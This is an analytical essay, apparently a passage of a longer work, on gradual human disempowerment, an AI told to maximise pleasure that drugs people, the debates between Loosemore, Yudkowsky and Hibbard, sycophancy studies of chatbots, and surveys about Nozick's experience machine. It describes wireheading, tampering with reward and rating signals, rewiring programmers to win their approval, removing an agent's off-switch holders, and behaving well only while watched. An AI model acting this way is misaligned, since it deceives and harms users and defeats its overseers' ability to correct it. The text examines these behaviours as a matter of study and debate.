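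If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, the need for people to do it would disappear. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. Wages would eventually collapse. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have as little reason to listen to its citizens as one that lives on oil revenue. It might also predict protests and stop them before they started. All this could happen without any AI plotting against people, even if each one did exactly what its owner asked.

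Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make people dependent on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. They think problems in one system tend to spread to others in this way, because companies can use money to influence laws and governments can use laws to influence culture.

At first people might lose only relative influence, becoming richer than ever while deciding less and less. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could hardly afford to live. Some things might still be cheap, and Kulveit and colleagues mention entertainment in virtual worlds and drugs that make it easy to stay in pleasurable states of mind. Joan might end up on something like the pump because bliss was one of the few things she could still afford. Giving an AI a better goal would not rescue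 her, because nobody would have set out to maximise her pleasure.

Chin and colleagues summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between several ways in which AI might disempower people. AI systems might actively exercise power over people, leave them unable to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding the future. Joan's machines do all three. Gradual disempowerment could begin with the third, and people might not notice because nothing would look like an attack.

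The strength of this argument depends on whether political influence follows economic usefulness. Pensioners seem to be an exception, since most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have a great deal of influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to be old themselves. That may be right, but no democracy has yet had nearly all its citizens stop working, so nobody knows how long their votes would keep counting. The argument describes a plausible way for people to lose control, but does much less to show how likely it is.

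Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, worry about an AI that sincerely tries to do what people want. Such a system chooses whatever it expects a person to judge best, given her intentions, but it can also affect those intentions. Joan will be hard to satisfy if she wants to learn the cello, see Peru and be a better mother, and much easier if she comes to want only a quiet evening in. An AI that is rewarded for satisfying people may drift towards making them easier to satisfy, even if it doesn't seek power and never lies.

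People who lose control might not notice. Mitelut and colleagues point out that people can feel in control when they aren't. Some psychological research suggests that subliminal cues can give people a false sense of having caused something. Mitelut and colleagues also simulated people who took advice from a simple learning program. When the program could influence what these people valued, it changed their goals drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. This toy model shows that a small, steady influence might add up, but it can't show how often this would happen to real people, who have friends to tell them that they've changed.

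Their remedy is to make an AI score each action's effect on people's future options, separately from any reward. Roughly, a person's agency is the sum of the values of her goals, where each value depends on how much the goal would contribute to her well-being and whether she could achieve it. Suppose Joan has three goals, each worth 5: driving her bus, seeing her daughter and enjoying herself. Her agency is 15. The pump reduces the first two values to 0 and raises the third to 30, so her agency doubles under the simple sum.

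Mitelut and colleagues foresee this problem, and multiply the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. The formula fails where Joan loses the most, because a goal worth 0 is still worth 0 after multiplication. Subtracting three points for every point lost would work better, since the pump would then add 25 points and subtract 30. But somebody would have to choose the number three, and with a low enough number the total would favor the pump again.

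They also concede in a footnote that AIs which chose people's goals for them might be safer and better for people than AIs that pursued the goals people had chosen. If so, it isn't obvious why we should care so much about staying in control.

### Is control worth keeping?

Someone who thinks control is only a means can argue that a society doesn't need the power to overrule an AI that governs well. Bus passengers want a good driver, and most would be alarmed if other passengers could steer too. In the same way, if the AI governs well, the power to overrule it only lets people reject decisions that are right.

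The arguments about error and permanence hold even if control is only a means. Bus passengers can trust Joan, their driver, partly because they can get off at the next stop and the company can sack her if she starts drinking. They need these powers only when something goes wrong. If an AI really did find and correct its own moral mistakes better than people could, the arguments would favour leaving it in charge. But we would need a way to check this, and we would have to do so while we could still act on what we found.

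Human rule also has a poor record. Kulveit and colleagues admit that societies run by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. As Chin and colleagues report, the philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that control isn't good in itself. Self-control usually is, but control over other people can be slavery. Some people have controlled others in much of what we call humanity's control over its affairs.

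If an AI had taken over the world in 1700 and shared the moral views of the people in power, it might have made slavery permanent. An AI with better moral views could have ended slavery at once and spared millions of people. Defenders of human control have to admit that this second AI would have done more good than people did in the next hundred years. They answer that hardly anyone alive in 1700 could have been trusted to tell the two AIs apart, and that the powerful would probably have preferred the first. People did eventually abolish slavery, far too late, and it helped that some enslaved people could escape and describe what had happened to them. This history is a fairly strong argument against making anything permanent, though only a weak defence of human rule.

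The harm done by waiting is harder to dismiss. For the hundred people in Joan's town with chronic pain, a year's delay adds up to about 1.75 million points of pain, which the free world's average of 60 doesn't show. It would be callous to tell them that their pain must continue while philosophers look for a better argument.

But nobody has to tell them that. The case from control rules out an outcome that people can't reverse, but it doesn't rule out pumps as such. Doctors could offer the drug to people in severe pain and pause it now and then to ask whether they wanted more, which would also teach everyone something about the drug. Some suffering might remain that only a permanent AI government could relieve, for example if people go on starting wars, but it would be far less than all the suffering in the free world.

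Waiting might also end in extinction, and a drugged humanity may well be better than none. If extinction is worth 0, the drugged world is better whether hedonism is true (100) or false (10). Ord counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes, but they need not be equally bad. If an AI were certain either to kill everybody or to drug everybody, a government that hated both outcomes should steer it towards drugging them.

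Most real choices would be less stark. Suppose a government is sure that hedonism is false, and can either accept the drugged world, worth 10, or try for the free world, worth 60, at some risk of extinction, worth 0. It should try for the free world as long as the risk of extinction is below five in six. Hardly anyone would accept a risk close to that. Perhaps most people think Joan's life on the pump is worth more than a sixth of a free one, even if they say otherwise, or perhaps they think killing everyone is bad in a way that a score of 0 leaves out.

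Anyone who cares about control has a reason to prefer life on a drip to human extinction, though some people say they would sooner see humanity die out. Machines can break down, and Joan might then wake up, find her daughter two floors below and start again, but humanity could not recover from extinction. The drugged world would be worse than extinction if the pumps began to cause pain instead, because nobody would be able to turn them off.

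## Would an AI told to maximise pleasure drug people?

Joan's story assumes that a machine with a pleasure objective would choose drugs. Marcus wrote only that it might, and gave no argument. Other writers have given one, but their critics think it fails because a machine stupid enough to misread its instructions so badly could hardly take over a town.

### From pleasure to a body on the ground

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) begins with a genie that will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe and never reconsider. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that follows orders to the letter. It is powerful enough to use methods nobody expected, and it responds only to precise rules, not to the common sense behind them. They think a superintelligent AI would be much the same, because by intelligence they mean only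 skill at achieving goals. That skill wouldn't make a machine honest or modest, or make it stop when it had done enough.

Suppose the designers want this AI to maximise human pleasure. They have to give it something to measure, and Muehlhauser and Helm try out a definition from neuroscience, on which pleasure isn't itself a sensation. The taste of a ripe pear, say, is one pattern of brain activity, and it becomes pleasant when small regions called hedonic hotspots add further activity, a "pleasure gloss". (Whether a drug could keep the gloss on for years is a question for brain science.)

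The AI can now compare plans by how much gloss they produce and what they cost. Joan's old life produced gloss through a long chain of causes. Somebody had to build the road and the bus, the rain had to fall in a particular way on the number 9 route, and Joan had to be in the mood to enjoy it. The AI could spend a fortune on better roads, and she might still worry about her knee. Or it could produce the gloss directly, with drugs, surgery or very small machines. Everything would then feel marvellous to her, even lying still while a machine turned her over.

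Muehlhauser and Helm go further, arguing that once the gloss no longer depends on what a person is sensing, the AI has no reason to provide varied sensations. It could rebuild people's brains to apply the maximum gloss to one experience that is easy to supply, "such as lying immobile on the ground". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the institute where they worked, describes people sitting quietly in jars.

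People survive in these versions only because the goal mentions them. Joan stays alive because Marcus's sentence includes the word "human". If the designers defined pleasure more broadly, as any signal that works as a reward in any mind, the AI could instead fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds and set each one's reward signal to the highest number it could hold.

Nick Bostrom reached a similar result in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI given the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. He called this kind of outcome *perverse instantiation*, which means satisfying a goal as stated while defeating the purpose of the people who stated it. An AI told to make us smile, for example, might paralyse our faces into permanent grins. Bostrom added that if the AI told to make us happy could copy our minds into a computer,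 it might go further and give the copies a digital drug, record one blissful minute and play it repeatedly on fast machines, provided that the copies still counted as "us".

All these derivations assume an AI that plans ahead and has a great deal of power. An AI without that power would have to raise Joan's pleasure in ways she accepted. The derivations also assume that the AI's goal concerns people's brains and not its own reward. Muehlhauser and Helm say in a footnote that they don't have in mind reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. An agent like that, if it had been rewarded whenever Joan felt good, might wirehead itself by setting its own reward to the maximum, and then ignore her. That might not be much safer for Joan, because the agent would still have a reason to get rid of anyone who could turn the signal off.

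Muehlhauser and Helm admit that nobody can predict exactly what such a machine would do. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that the highest-scoring plan probably wouldn't be one people would have chosen. Drugging people is a good candidate for such a plan because we already know that drugs can change how people feel without improving anything else.

### What the score leaves out

An AI could sacrifice whatever its designers leave out of its goal for a tiny gain in what they include. Suppose pleasure runs from 0 to 10. People in the free world average 6, and the drug raises them to 10 but takes away one unit of agency, meaning their ability to run their own lives. An AI that counts only pleasure would register a gain of 4 and no loss. It would also give up the unit of agency for a gain of 0.01.

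Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty, *w*, for each unit of lost agency. The free world still scores 6, and the drugged world scores 10 − *w*, so the AI leaves people alone only if *w* is greater than 4. If the designers choose a penalty of 3, the drugged world scores 7, and the AI drugs people just as it would with no penalty.

A penalty that was high enough at first might later be too low. If the AI invented a drug that raised pleasure to 30, beyond the old scale, the penalty would have to be more than 24. The designers could have tested the penalty only on drugs they knew about.

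They would also have to measure agency correctly. If their instruments pick up only half of the loss, the penalty has to be more than 8. If they measure agency by counting the decisions people make each day, the AI could give Joan a button for switching between two equally pleasant kinds of bliss, and she might press it two hundred times in a morning. Her measured agency wouldn't fall, so no penalty, however large, would protect her. An AI that searches for high scores will tend to find plans that score too high because of such errors.

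The designers could give up on weights and forbid the AI to harm anyone, but then they would have to define harm. As MIRI points out, if they define it as pain, the AI could rewire people so that they don't feel any. If they define it as any loss of agency, the AI may not be able to do anything, since even a new bus lane restricts somebody.

### Loosemore's objection

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore argues that stories of this kind, including Marcus's drip and MIRI's jars, contradict themselves. They describe a machine that is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet thinks benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. If a neighbour told us that the way to make everyone happy was to rewire them to enjoy sitting in bottles, we would doubt his sanity, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

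That is partly rhetoric, but he has a better argument about error. An AI that could take over the world would have to know a lot about how reasoning goes wrong. It would know that its more abstract concepts, surely including pleasure, have unclear boundaries, that new information can overturn old conclusions, that its probabilities might be mistaken, and that it sometimes had to cut a search short for lack of resources. Suppose a long chain of reasoning ends with forty thousand people on pumps, and everyone who knows what the instruction was for calls this a terrible mistake. An AI that really understood its own fallibility should take that as strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

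Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can produce conclusions that conflict violently with the evidence, and that a design error that makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. The machine would have to answer "I don't care" for the story to continue.

Loosemore calls the assumption behind this answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine built on the doctrine could never question its reasoning once it had reached a conclusion. But it would also know that its reasoning was fallible, which contradicts the doctrine. He expects the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it. He concludes that even the worst-designed AI of this type would make itself safe.

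He also doubts that anyone could build the kind of machine the stories need, which has an explicit goal, written as a statement, and calculates how well each possible future would satisfy it. In 2014 nobody had come close to building a general intelligence of that type. The general intelligences that did exist, he says, were about seven billion people, whose minds reach conclusions by satisfying many weak constraints at once. In a mind like that, the idea that people should enjoy themselves would be weighed against thousands of others, including the idea that people hate being taken away by force.

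Loosemore also defends a proposed safeguard, in which the AI checks its plans against what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had objected that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check before it acts would rewire anyone without checking first. The two seem to have different rules in mind. Rewiring the programmers would break the rule "ask before you do anything drastic", but it would be an effective way to follow the rule "make the programmers as satisfied as possible with your plans". So the safeguard might work if the rule were written correctly, but Yudkowsky worried that people would get it wrong.

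### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky had for years been having much the same argument with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In a 2001 article, Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned, as basic emotions, into more powerful machines, which would then receive positive reinforcement whenever people were happy.

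Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that "euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, would satisfy this goal, and so would a vast number of tiny mannequins. The design would seem to work until the AI had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied on the same mailing list that an intelligent mind would learn what human happiness involves. Its model of the world would link happiness to family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and drug addiction to unhappiness. He compared it to a baby, who at first values warmth and milk and later comes to love its mother. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that he never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

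Hibbard's answer is touching, but it is mostly evidence about Hibbard himself. A baby brings much more to the relationship than a liking for milk, and some babies still grow up to care about nobody. Rewarding a machine for happy voices might give it the concern Hibbard has for his wife, or only an interest in the sound.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard returned to the question in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also make it better than people at recognising human expressions, so tiny pictures would not fool it. He added that his newer design kept learning what happiness was, with people's agreement as the reinforcement. In another message that week, he criticised the idea that reinforcement learning could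 produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the AI "*is* the code", so there is no separate AI to look over the code and reject it if the results are silly. Mistaking a picture for a person looks stupid only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. The problem is worse because a young AI can't fill the galaxy with pictures, so its teachers never get the chance to mark them as wrong. By the time the AI can do it, it is too late to teach it. This also suggests an answer to Hibbard's point about reinforcement learning. A system with false beliefs about roads will crash and can learn from that, but a powerful system with the wrong goal may get everything it is aiming for, without any failure to learn from.

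Hibbard was probably right that a good recogniser could tell the pictures from people, and the example made his proposal look sillier than it was. The drug is a much better example for Yudkowsky's purposes, because Joan is human and her smile is sincere. A perfect recogniser of human happiness would rule out the mannequins and the molecular pictures but give Joan the highest score.

Hibbard later accepted part of this criticism. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he says that his 2001 proposal might cause an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. His example is an AI that earns rewards by helping a man with his work, then operates on the man's brain so that the rewards come whether or not it helps.

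His remedy is to have the AI judge the future by the values people hold before it changes them. The AI builds a model of each living person, shows the model a possible future, and asks for a score from 0 to 1. It then averages the scores. Suppose Joan as she is today would give the pump 0.1 and her free life 0.6, while Joan on the pump would give the pump 1. An AI that counted the later score would drug her, but one that counted today's would leave her alone. Hibbard also fixes the list of people whose scores count, so the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please. He concedes that nobody could compute his equations exactly. (Whether today's Joan deserves the last word is a question about people as much as machines.)

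The drip, then, is what we get from one way of measuring pleasure, and other measures invite other tricks.

| What the AI tries to raise | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Smiles and cheerful voices | Fix people's faces, or make dolls |
| What people say about their happiness | Frighten or train them into saying they are happy |
| Activity in the brain's pleasure circuits | Drugs, surgery or electrodes |
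| Reward signals in any kind of mind | Trillions of tiny minds |
| The ratings people give the AI | Flattery |

Williamson's humanoids got the second result from Underhill without even trying. Developers have been dealing with the last one for several years.

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Critics usually answer that Loosemore confuses what the AI knows with what it is trying to do. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a short online reply, the AI understands the protests about the drip and correctly concludes that its programmers now think its goal was a mistake. But nobody programmed it to do what its programmers want, so this belief doesn't change what it does.

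People can be like this too. A tax accountant who finds a loophole may know exactly what Parliament was trying to achieve, so an official who explains the law's purpose to her tells her nothing new. She uses the loophole because her job is to reduce her client's tax bill, not because she is confused, reasons badly or thinks she is infallible.

An AI could similarly be unsure about many things, such as whether the drug would still work after ten years or whether Joan's heart could stand it. If her protests contained evidence about her heart, it would take that evidence into account. But when Joan shouts that she doesn't want the pump, she gives it no reason to doubt that the pump would please her.

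This also undermines Loosemore's hope that the AI would redesign itself. An AI deciding whether to change its goal has to judge the change by its current goal. On the earlier figures, keeping the pleasure objective leads to a world that scores 10 and adopting the goal its makers intended leads to one that scores 6, so the AI would keep the pleasure objective.

A superintelligence would understand what we mean, but that doesn't ensure we could make it do what we mean. The designers have to put that instruction into the AI before it is clever enough to understand it, and they don't fully understand it themselves. A finished superintelligence could explain how to write the instruction perfectly, but it would have no reason to follow it unless it already cared about what people meant.

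This reply seems to defeat the charge of contradiction. An AI can know that it is fallible and that everyone hates its plan, and still go ahead without being inconsistent. But the scenario may still be unlikely, and Loosemore has a fairly strong point that people would give an AI small jobs long before they put it in charge of a population. An AI that took "make people happy" to mean the drip would probably have misread other requests as badly. If the bus company had asked it to reduce complaints, for example, it might have removed the complaints box. Somebody would have corrected such mistakes, and the AI might eventually have learned to ask before doing anything odd.

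The corrections could teach the AI to care about what the company wants, or just not to touch the box while anyone is looking. Either kind of AI would behave well as long as people could catch and correct it, so years of good behaviour wouldn't tell us which one we had. A better definition of intelligence wouldn't tell us either, because the answer depends on what a particular kind of training does to a particular kind of system. Since about 2022, there have been widely used systems in which researchers can study this.

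### What current systems add

The chatbots of 2025 and 2026 are very good at working out what people mean. Asked how to maximise human pleasure, a chatbot is likely to talk about friends, sleep and health, and it can explain why putting everyone on a drug drip isn't what the person meant. This counts heavily against the crude version of the story, in which a machine drugs everyone because it takes words too literally. Unlike Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, which recognised only precise specifications, chatbots routinely handle vague requests. Loosemore also seems right about the architecture so far, since nobody writes an explicit pleasure score into these systems.

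Language models' good understanding doesn't settle what training makes them do with it. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly. Often a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies the reward. This is surprisingly close to Hibbard's 2001 proposal, with approval instead of smiles. It therefore raises Yudkowsky's question in a practical form: what happens when the easiest way to earn a good rating isn't to help?

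One result is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or useful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it praised almost anything they said. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

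That was an unusually bad case, but the problem is more widespread. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from several companies more than 11,000 personal questions and statements. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, all chosen because the forum had said yes. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these.

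They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a model set up to do one or the other. Those who chatted with the flattering model rated themselves as about 25 per cent more in the right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger.

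They also liked the flattering model better. In the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title and reports two of the three experiments, people rated the flattering model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained its next model on those ratings would be training it to flatter. Many participants described the flattering model as objective or fair, about as often as people described the other model that way.

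The comparison in the live chat probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the researchers had told the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather talk to someone friendly than someone who condemns them. The experiment can't show how a tactful and honest adviser would have done, or separate the effect of praise from the effect of blame. The researchers tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may flatter people more or less.

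Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ordinary use instead. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation might disempower the user. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting him, or passed firm moral judgement on someone who wasn't there. In others, it wrote a delicate personal message in full, and the user apparently sent it word for word.

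The study found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. It was more common when people discussed relationships or how to live, and became more common over time. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment. Because the study measured only potential, it doesn't establish how many of these people ended up worse off or less able to decide things for themselves.

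Joan could easily have had one of these conversations a few years before the machines came. She quarrels with her daughter, and a chatbot tells her that she did nothing wrong and that her daughter is being selfish. It writes a message for her, which she sends unchanged. She gives the chatbot a thumbs-up and comes back the following week when her daughter hasn't replied.

This is very different from drugging a population. Approval isn't the same as pleasure, since people give good ratings to dull but useful answers and enjoy plenty of things they don't approve of. An AI that set out to maximise its ratings might not need to make people happy, because it could get the same score by tampering with the system that records it. Neither of these studies shows a chatbot planning beyond its next reply or trying to drug anybody. Flattery that a model learned in training can be annoying, and sometimes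 harmful, without being part of a plan.

The studies support one step in the argument against Loosemore. A system can understand people well and still learn to please them instead of helping them, and the people it pleases may not object. No comparable evidence supports the other steps, in which an AI has pleasure as its goal, makes long plans to raise it, and has the power to overrule a whole town. If somebody built an AI like that, it would probably do something like what the machines did to Joan. But developers who train their systems on approval are more likely to get the outcome Huxley expected, in which a dictator wouldn't need to force the pills on anyone because people would come back for more.

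## What surveys about the experience machine show

Huxley expected people to take soma willingly and Nozick expected them to refuse his experience machine, but neither ran a survey. Since about 2010, several philosophers have surveyed people about the machine, mostly by giving short scenarios to students or people online. The share who choose the machine has ranged from under 10% to nearly 90%, depending on the scenario.

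Hedonism could be true even if everybody rejected it, so no survey can refute it directly. But one version of Nozick's argument depends on most people refusing the machine because they value reality, and a survey can show how many refuse and give some idea of why. (Bramble's reading of the argument needs no head count, but anyone who relies on an intuition should worry if half of other people don't have it.)

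### Who refuses, and why

In August 2012 Dan Weijers, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, handed out survey sheets in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each sheet had one of seven stories about an experience machine. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 story, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality (Weijers 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*). Weijers found no statistically significant difference between the philosophy and marketing students.

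Nozick was right about how most people would answer. But Weijers also asked the students to explain their choice, and many of the explanations were poor evidence that they valued reality. According to Buscicchi, 34 per cent of the refusers ignored something the story had stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction or that they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*. Another 10 per cent added things that the story doesn't contain, which Weijers called *overactive imagination*, and 9 per cent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". That last answer is a good hedonist reason to refuse, since the exits are part of Nozick's story.

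Weijers may have disqualified too many answers. He counted students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations, but Buscicchi objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. Weijers also admits that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. A student might recoil from the machine because it would cut her off from the world, but write that it might break because that was the first reason she could put into words. We therefore can't just subtract a third of the 66 refusals, but we also can't count them all as preferences for reality.

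### Waking up in the machine

Even people who accept every stipulation might refuse the machine because they are used to the life they have. *Status quo bias* is an unwarranted preference for what one takes to be the present state of affairs. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes two well-known examples. In one, researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap at no cost. Random assignment should have given about half of them the reward they liked less, but only about 10 per cent swapped. In the other, some electricity customers had an expensive, reliable supply and others had a cheaper one that failed more often. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, with the customer's current service marked. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the service they already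 had, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

In Nozick's story, the reader's present life is also the real one, so refusing the machine could reflect either a preference for reality or a bias towards the life one already has. In 1994, Adam Kolber suggested separating the two by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, gave students a story in which a machine had produced their whole lives so far (*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, 2010). In the story, as quoted in the 2022 blog post *a response to experience machine*, an official explains that the student was connected by mistake in place of somebody else. The official says that any unpleasantness so far was only a preface to greater pleasure, like queueing for concert tickets. The student can stay connected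 and forget the conversation, or go back to real life.

De Brigard wrote four versions, which differed in what they said about real life, and gave each one to 24 students.

| What the student learned about real life | Would stay in the machine | Would return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| It is not at all like the life you have known | 59% | 41% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
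| You are in a maximum security prison | 87% | 13% |

He concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they have, whether real or virtual, and that their refusal of Nozick's machine is therefore not evidence that they value reality.

The prison version, in which only 3 of the 24 (13 per cent) chose reality, adds little to his case, because someone who cared a great deal about reality could still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. Buscicchi quotes the 13 per cent as the effect of reversing Nozick's question without mentioning the prison, which makes the effect look larger than it was. The Monaco version is better evidence, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious.

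But the results are also awkward for De Brigard. When students heard nothing about real life, 13 of the 24 would have given up everyone they had ever known to go there. Status quo bias should have kept them in the machine, so something fairly strong must have drawn them out. It may have been curiosity, or a hope that real life would be more fun, but a concern for reality is an obvious candidate. With samples this small, it is hard to say more. The difference between the results for Monaco and for no description at all is one student. (The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that these students had no previous exposure to philosophy, while Buscicchi says that they were studying it.)

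In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the explanations of why people refuse the machine, and points to Second Life, an online virtual world where some users find meaning and fulfilment. Second Life is a weak comparison, though, because the other characters are controlled by real people and everybody can log off.

### Bias or loyalty?

In 2011, Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's samples were too small and that De Brigard had said too little about how he ran the surveys. Smith also thought the comparison was unfair, because someone who leaves the machine loses all her friends and family, and she could mind that without being biased.

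Smith surveyed people of varied ages and backgrounds in two countries. He stressed that anyone who returned to reality would have to start life afresh, and 71 per cent preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's most similar version. Weijers thinks this extra emphasis explains most of the gap. He also takes the similarity between the two results as some evidence that students answer much as other people do.

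Weijers later tested the importance of relationships directly. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a conference talk, describes an offer of a permanent place in a machine for one person. Its occupant would meet only simulated people, including "enhanced versions" of her favourites, and would never know that they weren't real. Of 140 Americans surveyed through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 42 per cent thought that accepting would be best for them. Weijers told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. In this group, 68 per cent thought that accepting would be best.

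Such a big difference suggests that much of what people value in reality is the other people in it. Weijers has argued that preferring a real family to a simulated one that feels the same or better is irrational. But this seems to assume that only feelings matter, which is the point in dispute. Suppose Joan turns down a machine that would give her a kinder and funnier version of her daughter, because she wants her actual daughter. She wants something the machine can't provide, so she isn't just clinging to the familiar. A hedonist has to say that having her actual daughter would do her no good beyond how it felt.

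In Weijers's first group, people who were more interested in virtual reality, or who had felt more depressed during the past week, were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, which he called "fishing", so these links may not hold up in a new sample.

### A stranger called Boris

De Brigard's reversal makes the machine the status quo, so it may only replace a bias towards reality with a bias towards the machine. To avoid both biases, Weijers invented a stranger called Boris, who has just discovered that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one of the two for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. The reader is asked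 what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends and assuming that the machines always work perfectly.

This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's story. Weijers's notes imply that this was 42 students out of 77, a sample too small to distinguish the result from an even split. Stevenson (2018) explains in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists have used results like this to deny that there is any widespread intuition against hedonism.

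Weijers's other stories show where the change came from. Removing distractions from Nozick's story, while still asking people about their own lives, accounted for about 16 points. Asking about a stranger added about 12, and dividing the stranger's past between reality and the machine added about 12 more. Only this last change did nothing except neutralise the status quo, and it produced less than a third of the total difference. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, since the reader isn't giving up her own life, but people may also think less carefully about what a stranger would lose.

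Weijers had tried the Boris story on another set of students in 2011, with one difference in wording. In the 2011 version, the machine's users "still made autonomous decisions" and faced tough situations. In the 2012 version, it only "felt like" they did, and they "didn't really do these things". In 2011, 75 of 124 students, or about 60 per cent, chose the machine for Boris, six points more than in 2012. Some students may have minded the loss of autonomy, but these results don't show whether they did. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way, and the students came from different classes in different years. The new wording also made the striving and the grief unreal, so even a large drop might have had nothing to do with autonomy.

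### The same pleasure on both sides

Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that even an unbiased majority for the machine wouldn't support hedonism. The machine offers much more pleasure, and someone could value reality for its own sake and still think that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's students may have thought this way, since far more of them preferred the machine to a real life in prison than to a real life in Monaco.

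Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life and knew it, and gave it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

The survey had no box for people who thought the two lives equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. Buscicchi considers this mistake serious enough to undermine the whole study. Cosker-Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that people who thought so would have split about evenly between the two boxes. This reply answers the objection about the missing box fairly well, but it does less to address the freebie problem, since Boris still gave up no pleasure by living in reality.

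Even if the result shows that most people give reality some weight, it can't show how much. Someone who counted a day of real life as worth an extra 50 points would choose reality for Boris if the pleasure was equal, but would still send Joan to the pump, which gives her 160 points more a day than her old life did. Nozick's original question is a better test for a large weight, because choosing reality means giving up pleasure, but it is also the one that people answer with worries about power cuts.

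### A pill instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested a short version of Nozick's story and two alternatives, which were meant to be less artificial and to disrupt people's lives less than connecting them to a machine. One was an *experience pill*, which gives people pleasant experiences. The other was a pill that improves a person's overall functioning.

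Only 29 per cent accepted the machine, but 53 per cent accepted the experience pill. (These figures come from Buscicchi, who gives none for the functioning pill.)

A defender of Nozick can easily explain this rise of 24 points. The machine replaces the world, while the pill changes only how people feel about it, much as cocaine does. Someone on the pill can still see her real daughter and go to her real job. If people value contact with reality, they should mind the pill less than the machine, as they do.

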